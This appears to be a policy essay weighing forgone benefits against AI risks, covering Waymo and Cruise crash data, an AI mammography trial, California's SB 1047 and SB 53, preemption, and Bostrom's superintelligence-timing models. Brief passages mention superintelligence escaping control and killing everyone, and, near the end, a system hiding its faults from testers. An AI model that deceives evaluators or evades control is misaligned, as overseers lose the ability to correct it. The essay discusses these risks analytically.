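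The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash figure upwards, which favours its own cars, because companies must report every injury crash but people don't report about a third of theirs. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

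Two other studies give confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true figure probably lies. *Do time of day and day of week matter when comparing Waymo’s*, by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also adjusts for the hours when the cars drive, because Waymo does more of its driving late at night, when people crash more. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), is a separate study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

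| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| | | Airbag deployed | 86% | 80–93% |
| | | Serious injury or death | 90% | 78–100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| | | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

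Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 22% met this test, and compared the Waymo crashes among them with crashes that human drivers had reported. These judgments are subjective, but they don't depend on Waymo's adjustment, and the result for injuries is almost the same.

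The IIHS results vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The study had too few crashes with cyclists to tell whether Waymo was better or worse. Waymo's larger and later dataset shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

The age of Waymo's cars explains little of their safety advantage over human-driven cars. According to Waymo's description of an insurance study covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

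Empty cars are a more serious complication. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury rate, and it adds traffic that a private car would not. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per mile of *passenger* travel would be about 64% below the figure for private cars instead of 82%, which is still a large benefit.

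None of these studies measures deaths precisely. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues examined, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce only about six. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate estimate. Its cars also drive mostly on pre-mapped city streets in places with little snow, and they have driven few miles on freeways. Applying its 82% figure to all American road deaths would assume that the cars do equally well on rural highways in winter.

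At the rates Waymo reports, every additional 100 million miles of the same kind of driving in its present cities would prevent about 310 injury crashes, including about 20 serious ones. To blame a regulation for crashes that were not avoided, a critic would have to show how many driverless miles it had prevented. Regulation is only one of the things that hold driverless cars back. Kalra and Groves also listed liability, insurance, roads, privacy and cybersecurity. Private owners replace their cars slowly, and half of Americans told pollsters in the 2010s that they did not trust driverless cars at all.

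### Cruise: when an early release goes wrong

Releasing driverless cars too early can also create a countervailing risk, because a bad crash could turn people against them and delay their benefits. Groves warned in 2017 that the technology might end up "on ice for 20 years" (Transport Topics, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). Kalra thought the best policy probably lay somewhere between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting for cars that are nearly perfect.

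A test of this came on 2 October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit the pedestrian and then dragged them along the road. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, with no end date given in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* attributes the suspension to the danger and to Cruise's failure to disclose the full details of the collision. Cruise said it had shared its video promptly. It then stopped its driverless taxis across the country, as *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* describes.

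The reaction threatened other companies too. On the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney repeated a demand that another state regulator reverse the unlimited expansion of all driverless vehicles in the city (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Teoh and colleagues say the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

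But the suspension did not stop the technology. Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. The damage fell mainly on Cruise, which had caused it, perhaps partly because the permit system let California remove one fleet without banning the rest. Cruise may also have deserved to be singled out, since *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that its driverless cars had crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. It is harder to say whether they were more dangerous than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data, so the benefits forgone through the suspension are unknown.

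Critics of regulation would expect officials to suspend driverless cars too quickly, because officials have the same incentive to delay as drug regulators. In this case, a pedestrian had been seriously injured and the company had given officials incomplete evidence, which would worry even a regulator without that bias.

The risk of a backlash is a good reason to delay driverless cars by a year or two to make them safer, but a poor reason to delay them by twenty. Suppose, using RAND's dates, that the cars had gone on sale in 2020 and a crash in 2023 had led to a 20-year ban. They would have returned in 2043, only three years later than under the cautious policy. As long as engineers kept improving the cars during the ban, early release would be slightly worse than waiting if a backlash were certain, and far better if it were unlikely.

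Some precautions would sacrifice very little of the benefit of driverless cars. RAND noted in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. A 2021 federal order supplied half of the missing data by making companies report crashes, and every Waymo study described above except the insurance one relies on it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies still don't have to report the other half, which is how far their cars drive. Requiring them to do so would not keep any safe car off the road.

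### Breast screening in Sweden

The evidence on breast screening is better in one respect, because researchers could randomly assign women to AI or ordinary care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a trial in which 105,915 Swedish women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read the scans of about half the women, as is usual in Sweden. For the others, software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

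Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. The rest were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. RACGP reports that false alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Interval cancers matter because they include tumours that the radiologists missed and tumours that grow fast. The trial found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* credits AI with this reduction, but the trial did not establish that. The rates amount to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance alone often produces a gap of 11. The researchers designed the trial to check whether AI was appreciably worse than two radiologists,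 and they found that it was not.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, either. By the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. If all 80 extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Some were probably tumours that the next screening would have caught in time. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish these possibilities, and the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

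So nobody can yet calculate how many deaths, if any, would result from delaying AI in breast screening. If the fall in interval cancers is real, there would be about 210 fewer for every million women screened, and only some of those 210 women would otherwise have died. The saving in radiologists' time is much better established. It would be smaller in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each scan.

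Much of the wait for this tool was spent gathering evidence. The first women joined the trial in April 2021 and the full results came out in January 2026, nearly five years later, because the researchers had to recruit 100,000 women and then follow them for two years. A health service could have bought the software in 2021, but it would have been guessing about missed cancers, much as doctors once guessed about drugs that steadied the heartbeat. Even after a good trial, hospitals have to pay for the software, connect it to their equipment and persuade radiologists to rely on it.

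### Limits on use and limits on development

In both cases, the rules that could delay the benefit govern *use*. A driverless taxi needs a permit and screening software needs approval as a medical device. If the tool is as good as the evidence suggests, people lose benefits every month that an official withholds permission, and someone can at least try to estimate that loss.

Limits on *developing* frontier models, by contrast, need not delay driverless cars or breast screening. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 and the Swedish trial began in 2021, both before ChatGPT existed. Both could have gone ahead even if governments had frozen the development of general-purpose models in 2020. Several current proposals would not delay such projects either. Examples are requiring a laboratory to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, and slowing the pace of frontier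 development, provided that existing products stay on sale. People who cite road deaths as a reason to leave frontier development alone are therefore relying on a benefit that such limits need not affect.

Whether precautionary AI rules would affect driverless cars depends on how the rules are drafted. The proposal to license every engineer who builds commercial AI products would cover the people who write driving software as well as those who train frontier models. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could also apply to a very large driving system, unless legislators exempted it.

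The two kinds of rule also deal with different dangers. A faulty driverless car injures a few people at a time, the crash is hard to hide, and the regulator can withdraw the fleet within weeks. Wildavsky's trial-and-error approach therefore suits driverless cars, though it may not suit frontier models. It is consistent to favour quick permits for cars and slow development of frontier models. Anyone who wants strict rules for both needs a separate argument for the cars.

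Opponents of limits on development can reasonably reply that better general models would also improve driving and screening tools. These models can write and test software, generate rare driving situations for practice, or combine a scan with the rest of a patient's records. Waymo's researchers have built an experimental driving system on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. On this view, a limit on frontier models would still delay safer cars and better screening, though the delay would be harder to see.

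How much a limit on general AI models would delay these benefits depends on which stage is slow. Suppose a new screening tool needs two years of software development, three years of trials and five years to spread through hospitals. A better general model that doubled the speed of development would deliver the tool a year sooner. If a limit held that model back for a year, developers would finish half the work in that year and the other half in the next six months, so the tool would arrive six months later than it could have. The trials and the spread through hospitals would still take eight years.

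A six-month delay still matters if the tool saves lives, and a single limit might delay hundreds of tools. The loss would also grow if general models could shorten the trials, or if a limit lasted for decades. But software can't shorten a two-year follow-up, and it didn't prevent Cruise from losing its permits. The reply is strongest for undiscovered treatments, because progress on those is held up more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of permission.

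## California's SB 1047: the objection in the making of an AI law

In 2024 California nearly adopted the first American law aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Because none of the disasters that worried the bill's supporters had happened, much of the argument was about what people would have to give up to prevent them.

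### What the bill required

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a state senator. (Jonathan Wiener, who co-wrote *Risk versus Risk*, is a different person.) According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, along with versions that someone had spent more than $10 million modifying. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to:

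- protect it against theft and misuse;
- have a way to shut it down promptly;
- write, publish and follow a safety plan.

The plan had to include tests for "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted largely on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a person.

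Before releasing the model, the developer would have to check whether it could cause such harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million or $30 million. Courts could also award damages.

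SB 1047 was milder than American drug law because no official had to approve a model before its release. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, called licensing overly invasive and pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended it. The bill also addressed a countervailing risk of its own by requiring a developer who shut a model down to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

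### The veto message

Newsom (2024) objected that the bill might curtail innovation that serves the public, which would be a forgone benefit. He complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, even if no one used the system for risky work. That would be a good objection to a rule about narrow software. But a general-purpose model that summarises emails for one customer may help another write malicious code, so its developer can't make it safe by considering only the first customer.

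Newsom also warned of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and would be exempt. If so, the bill would remove less of the target risk than people suppose, but that gap would not add any risk. The bill would create a countervailing risk only if it made someone less careful, for instance if officials assumed they had dealt with AI and stopped watching small models.

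How much this complacency would matter depends on how the risk is divided between large and small models. Suppose large models account for 80% of the risk and the bill halves the risk they pose. Complacency would have to triple the risk from small models to cancel the gain. If large models account for only 20%, the risk from small models would have to rise by only one-eighth. Newsom gave no evidence for the complacency or for any particular division of risk.

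He did identify a real gap. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that it could not have changed the cost threshold. If developers learned to build dangerous models for $20 million, the legislature would have had to amend the law to cover them. But closing the gap in advance would have put the bill's duties on many more companies and increased the forgone benefits.

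Senator Wiener complained after the veto that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. This charge of inconsistency is a little unfair, since a rule based on how people use AI could exempt some large models and cover some small ones. Wiener also said that companies' voluntary safety commitments were unenforceable. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, also quotes Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, who called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

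Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols. But he wanted them to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and he did not explain how much evidence would be enough.

### Open models and departing companies

Other critics had made more specific predictions that summer. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Senator Wiener that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they were liable for what strangers did with them (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose maker could switch it off.

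Senator Wiener replied that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the developer's possession. This answered her point about entrepreneurs who ran their own copies, but not her point about liability. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent copies and lightly modified versions from causing critical harm, and a developer has little control over a copy on someone else's computer.

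Losing open models would mainly have been a forgone benefit for the small companies that rely on them. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) also warned of a countervailing risk. Outside researchers use open models to study how AI works internally and how to make it safer, so fewer releases could slow safety research. If so, the bill would have increased the danger it targeted. The effect might have been small, because researchers could still have studied open models below the threshold. But those models may lack the abilities that make the largest ones dangerous.

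Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, predicted that the bill would burden startups and drive companies out of California. It also said Chinese developers were catching up. Some of its objections concerned criminal penalties that legislators later removed. Senator Wiener answered that companies could not avoid the duties by moving away, because the duties applied to any company doing business in California. He added that people had wrongly predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law. A company could still have withheld a model from Californians, as Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe.

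### Permission by default

These objections reflected a more general view, "permissionless innovation", that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Thierer (2022) defended this view in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*. Citing Wildavsky, he argued that a precautionary rule can restrict too much and still miss harms that nobody foresaw. He preferred to deal with problems after they appeared, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

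Thierer accepted the strictest precautions against harms that were "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", or that directly threatened life, and he included autonomous weapons among them. The mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent qualify if any one of these features is enough, but probably not if the harm must also be highly probable. Thierer wanted critics of a technology to prove the danger with a proper risk analysis, which suggests that he would require high probability.

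In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel proposed judging each AI rule by evidence that the problem is real, evidence that the rule would work, and a comparison of its costs and benefits. He complained that reformers were choosing solutions before they understood the problem. He accepted that existential risks might need more aggressive measures if someone showed they were large enough, but warned against "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides every other consideration.

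To see how such a test might treat SB 1047, suppose that ten developers together spent $50 million a year on compliance and that the bill delayed nothing useful. If the only danger were a $500 million cyberattack, the bill would have to prevent one every ten years to pay for itself. If the danger were a $100 billion disaster, the bill would only have to lower its annual probability by 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can show whether a safety plan achieves this for a disaster that has never happened. If a rule must wait for such evidence, the test puts the burden of proof on the regulator, much like Thierer's default.

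Some critics wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommended this for large language models, arguing that risk rules designed for earlier kinds of AI did not suit them. A column celebrating the veto, *A victory for innovation and open source*, called it a fundamental mistake to regulate the technology rather than its applications. Regulating uses would spare most harmless work, but like approval before sale, it may come too late if someone steals a model or its developer misuses it.

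### Kaivanto's model: restrict, permit or wait

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, offers a way to decide when a regulator should act before the evidence is in. He borrows signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people and machines pick out a real signal from noise. In outline, it works like this:

1. A product is either harmless or harmful, and the regulator has a rough probability for each.
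2. A test gives the product a score. Harmful products score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so the test can mislead. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means a better test.
3. The regulator compares the expected costs of the two errors:

**cost ratio = (chance harmless × cost of a needless restriction) ÷ (chance harmful × cost of a missed danger)**

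4. This ratio determines the score above which the regulator should restrict the product. If harmless products score 0 on average, the formula is:

**cut-off = ln(cost ratio) ÷ d′ + d′ ÷ 2**

5. When the ratio is very low, the cut-off is so low that almost any score would lead to a restriction. There is no point in waiting for the test, so the regulator restricts at once. When the ratio is very high, the regulator permits at once. In between, the result could change the decision, so the regulator waits and monitors.

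Each term in the ratio is the extra loss from making the wrong decision instead of the right one. Kaivanto illustrates "almost any score" with a tolerance of about 0.4%. If d′ is 1, this tolerance means restricting immediately when the ratio is below about 1/23 and permitting immediately when it is above about 23.

A hypothetical AI tool has a 10% chance of being harmful. Restricting it needlessly would lose $1 billion of benefits, and d′ is 1.

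| Cost of a missed danger | Cost ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 300 | Permit at once |
| $3 billion | 3 | Wait and monitor |
| $300 billion | 0.03 | Restrict at once |

Suppose that in the last case the restriction itself does $10 billion of harm, perhaps by pushing people towards a worse tool. A needless restriction then costs $11 billion, and a missed danger costs $290 billion more than restricting, because restricting no longer avoids the whole loss. The ratio rises to about 0.34, and the right decision changes to waiting. A countervailing risk only one-thirtieth the size of the danger can change the decision because the restriction would certainly cause its harm, while the tool is probably harmless.

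Better tests also make waiting more attractive. If d′ were 2, the regulator would wait at any ratio between about 1/1,500 and 1,500, which includes all three cases in the table. If the tests were worthless, waiting would achieve nothing, and everyone would want to restrict or permit at once, depending on how they estimated the losses. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why people who distrust the science of AI risk end up in opposing camps.

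He concludes that weak precaution is compatible with the "innovation principle", which European industry groups promoted as a counterweight to precaution. In their weak forms, both principles require regulators to count both kinds of error. The strong forms in effect treat one kind of error as infinitely bad, so no evidence could change the decision. But his formula doesn't settle whether people may use a product during the wait, which is often what the two sides disagree about.

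### Why sandboxes suit narrow tools

Regulators already have a method for waiting and monitoring. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product under supervision, on a small scale and for a limited time, often six months. The limits keep the possible losses small, and the company and the regulator both learn what the product does. Britain's medicines regulator opened one in 2024 for AI medical devices. Breast-screening software would suit a sandbox well, because a regulator can list the ways it might fail and roughly how serious each failure would be.

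Kaivanto argues that the method does not suit foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. The models' uses are open-ended, and some users will be careless or malicious. People can combine the models with other tools or run them in another country. Nobody can credibly list all the errors, let alone estimate their costs, so the cost ratio is unknown. He concludes that a sandbox for foundation models would need some other justification.

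This means nobody can show that a missed danger would do enough harm to justify a rule, which opponents of regulation might welcome. Nobody can calculate the harm of a needless restriction either, since that depends on the same open-ended list of uses. Regulators must then fall back on a default. Thierer's default is permission, while Sachs, who defends strong precaution, would regulate until the developer shows that the risk is acceptable. The same problem weakens Broughel's test, which needs figures that Kaivanto thinks are unavailable.

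The difficulty is smaller for a mild rule. Kaivanto stresses that the losses from a mistake depend on the exact restriction. Society loses everything a harmless model would have done if a government bans it, but mainly some staff time if the government only makes its developer publish a safety plan. So a regulator can set a rough upper limit on the losses from a needless mild rule, even without knowing how much harm a missed danger would cause. Kaivanto's argument therefore helps supporters of modest duties more than supporters of a ban. SB 1047 is harder to classify, because its liability rules might have discouraged open models.

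### SB 53: what survived

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a second bill by Senator Wiener, SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly described a draft of the bill as a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency and did not set standards for companies' safety plans.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
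| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described most of that bill's safeguards as requirements to have a policy, publish it and follow it. SB 53 keeps those requirements and drops most of the others. Its main duties still apply only to the largest developers, so Newsom's warning about smaller models applies equally to the law he signed. He may have decided that this gap mattered less when the rules imposed so little burden.

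There is little public evidence of what harm SB 53 has done. It took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence against predictions that companies would leave California, because those predictions were about a stricter bill. SB 53 does not forbid any release, so its forgone benefits should be small, unless companies hold back models to avoid awkward disclosures. For the same reason, it probably removes less of the target risk. A company can comply by publishing and following a plan that tolerates serious danger. However, incident reports could give regulators a better signal, which in Kaivanto's model makes both kinds of error less likely.

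### The federal attempt to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried to get the federal government to override them (preemption). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested each federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state laws.

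The economic case for preemption is that complying with many different state laws means forgoing benefits, because companies spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on their products. Small companies can least afford this. OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that AI laboratories should only have to meet federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. The size of the loss depends on whether the laws conflict. A company can cheaply adapt one safety plan for three states that require similar plans, but if one state requires what another forbids, it may have to withdraw its product from one of them.

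Preemption creates a countervailing risk if Congress removes the state rules without replacing them. In 2024, Senator Wiener defended state action by pointing out that Congress had passed almost no major technology law for decades. A regulatory gap of a few years could last through several generations of AI models, though it might do little harm in a slower-moving industry.

A June 2026 draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, dealt with part of this problem. It would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that this applies to laws on AI *development*. In exchange, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes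 State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

SB 53, the California law that the draft would have displaced, has no such audits, so the draft might have reduced the danger from frontier models more than SB 53 does. That would depend on what the auditors could demand and what happened when a company failed an audit. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

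The dispute was still unresolved in December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard could follow. A standard with real audits would spare companies the cost of conflicting rules without leaving a gap in protection. But if Congress chose the wrong standard, it would apply to the whole country, and no state could test whether a different one worked better.

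## When to build superintelligence: weighing deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe

Critics of SB 1047 mostly warned about lost products and departing companies. Others say that slowing AI kills people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm opposed the bill, wrote that any slowdown would do so, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He did not estimate the number of these deaths or subtract those that AI might cause.

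Dario Amodei described the benefits in more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He thought they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which might eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan.

Amodei did not expect instant cures, because even very capable AI would face bottlenecks. Experiments must wait for cells and animals to grow. Researchers may lack the data to answer a question, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow people down, and physics makes some things impossible. Clinical trials are also slow, but Amodei argued that this is partly because most new drugs barely work. A drug with a large effect can get through trials much faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines did.

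The number of lives lost to a delay depends, as with a delayed drug, on how well the technology works and how soon people can use it. It also depends on how dangerous the technology is. By 2026 Amodei himself favoured pacing AI development to give safety researchers more time.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the benefits and the danger in one calculation. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might cure diseases and reverse ageing, but it might also escape control and kill everyone. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation on a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without treatment, whereas other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will die within a few decades unless medicine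 changes radically.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it was launched, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Deciding whether to delay therefore requires both the death toll and an estimate of how much safer the delay would make the launch.

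Bostrom works from a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by its effects on people who already exist, not on people who might come to exist. He measures those effects in years of life, adjusted for quality. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Launching now gives people a longer expected life if

**catastrophe probability < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)**

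Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is that chance after a successful launch. The quality of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If the chance of dying stays the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by that chance.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so m₀ is 1/40. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. They could then expect to live another 1,400 years. If life became longer but no better, the threshold would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

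Amodei's bottlenecks hardly affect the 97.1% threshold. If rejuvenation arrived ten years after the launch and people died at today's rate in the meantime, the threshold would fall only to 96.4%.

But we could build superintelligence now, later, or never, and waiting may make it safer. Similarly, a patient who would accept a 50% risk of death if the alternative were no operation may still prefer to wait for a better surgeon.

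### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

A simplified version, which values only life after the launch, shows how the calculation works. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying while they wait, and r the yearly rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. To benefit, the person has to survive until the launch, and the launch has to go well. When the risk is p, waiting slightly longer reduces their chance of benefiting in proportion to m × (1 − p) and increases it in proportion to r × p. These balance, and it is time to launch, when

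**risk of catastrophe = m ÷ (m + r)**

Suppose the risk starts at 50%, m is 2.5% (Bostrom's 1/40), and r is 10%. Under the rule, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 20%, which takes about nine years. Launching at once would give each person a 50% chance of benefiting. Waiting nine years raises that chance to 64%, because about 80% of people are still alive and the launch has an 80% chance of going well. After 20 years the launch is much safer, but so many people have died that the chance is only 57%.

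| Rate at which risk falls | Launch when risk is | Wait, starting from 50% | Wait in Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 71% or less | None | None |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | 5 years | 3.9 years |

The last row differs mainly because Bostrom uses "50% a year" to mean that the risk halves every year, which corresponds to an r of about 69%. With that rate, the simplified rule gives 3.8 years.

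His full table follows the same pattern. Very slow progress favours an early launch, because waiting achieves so little. Very fast progress also means a short wait, because safety researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest waits come from a very high starting risk that falls slowly: 58.1 years if it starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year. With a starting risk of 5%, the model never recommends waiting more than about eight months. (One entry is a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table has 14.3 years, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.)

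Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate, which makes the wait it recommends noticeably too short. He gets 2.5% a year by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 years, but the actual rate is now about 0.8% and will rise as the people now alive age. At a constant 0.8%, the simplified rule gives a wait of about 19 years instead of nine. That is probably too long, because it leaves out the later rise in the death rate.

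### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another. This is how they change the recommended wait when the starting risk is 50%:

| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
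| Plus risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. It usually favours waiting, because the centuries of life that superintelligence might add are far away while the danger of the launch is close. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favour launching earlier, because people want the better life sooner.

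Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom models this risk aversion by assuming that extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many, and he takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics.

The recommended waits don't change much when risk falls by 10% or 50% a year. But the recommended launch dates carry startling risks. With all three refinements, the chance of catastrophe at launch is 48% in the slow case, 21% in the middle case and 4% in the fast one. Risk aversion about one's own lifespan evidently does little to make a person cautious about other people's lives.

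### A short pause at the end

In the models so far, safety research progresses steadily. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence. Researchers could then examine the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with their work. After this burst, progress would slow as they ran out of easier problems.

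In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best policy is to pause for 1.3 years, until the 25% stage ends. If the decision maker could also speed up development, the best policy would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

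By these figures, the extinction risk at launch is about 20% if AGI arrives on schedule and 26% if it arrives immediately. In the model, launching five years sooner justifies six more percentage points of risk.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers can test it as they work. The system launches sooner if it keeps passing and later if it fails. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

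Bostrom's advice to hurry assumes a burst of safety progress once researchers have a powerful system to study. If that system can hide its faults from testers, studying it may help much less than he expects. His advice also requires someone to pause just when the technology is most valuable.

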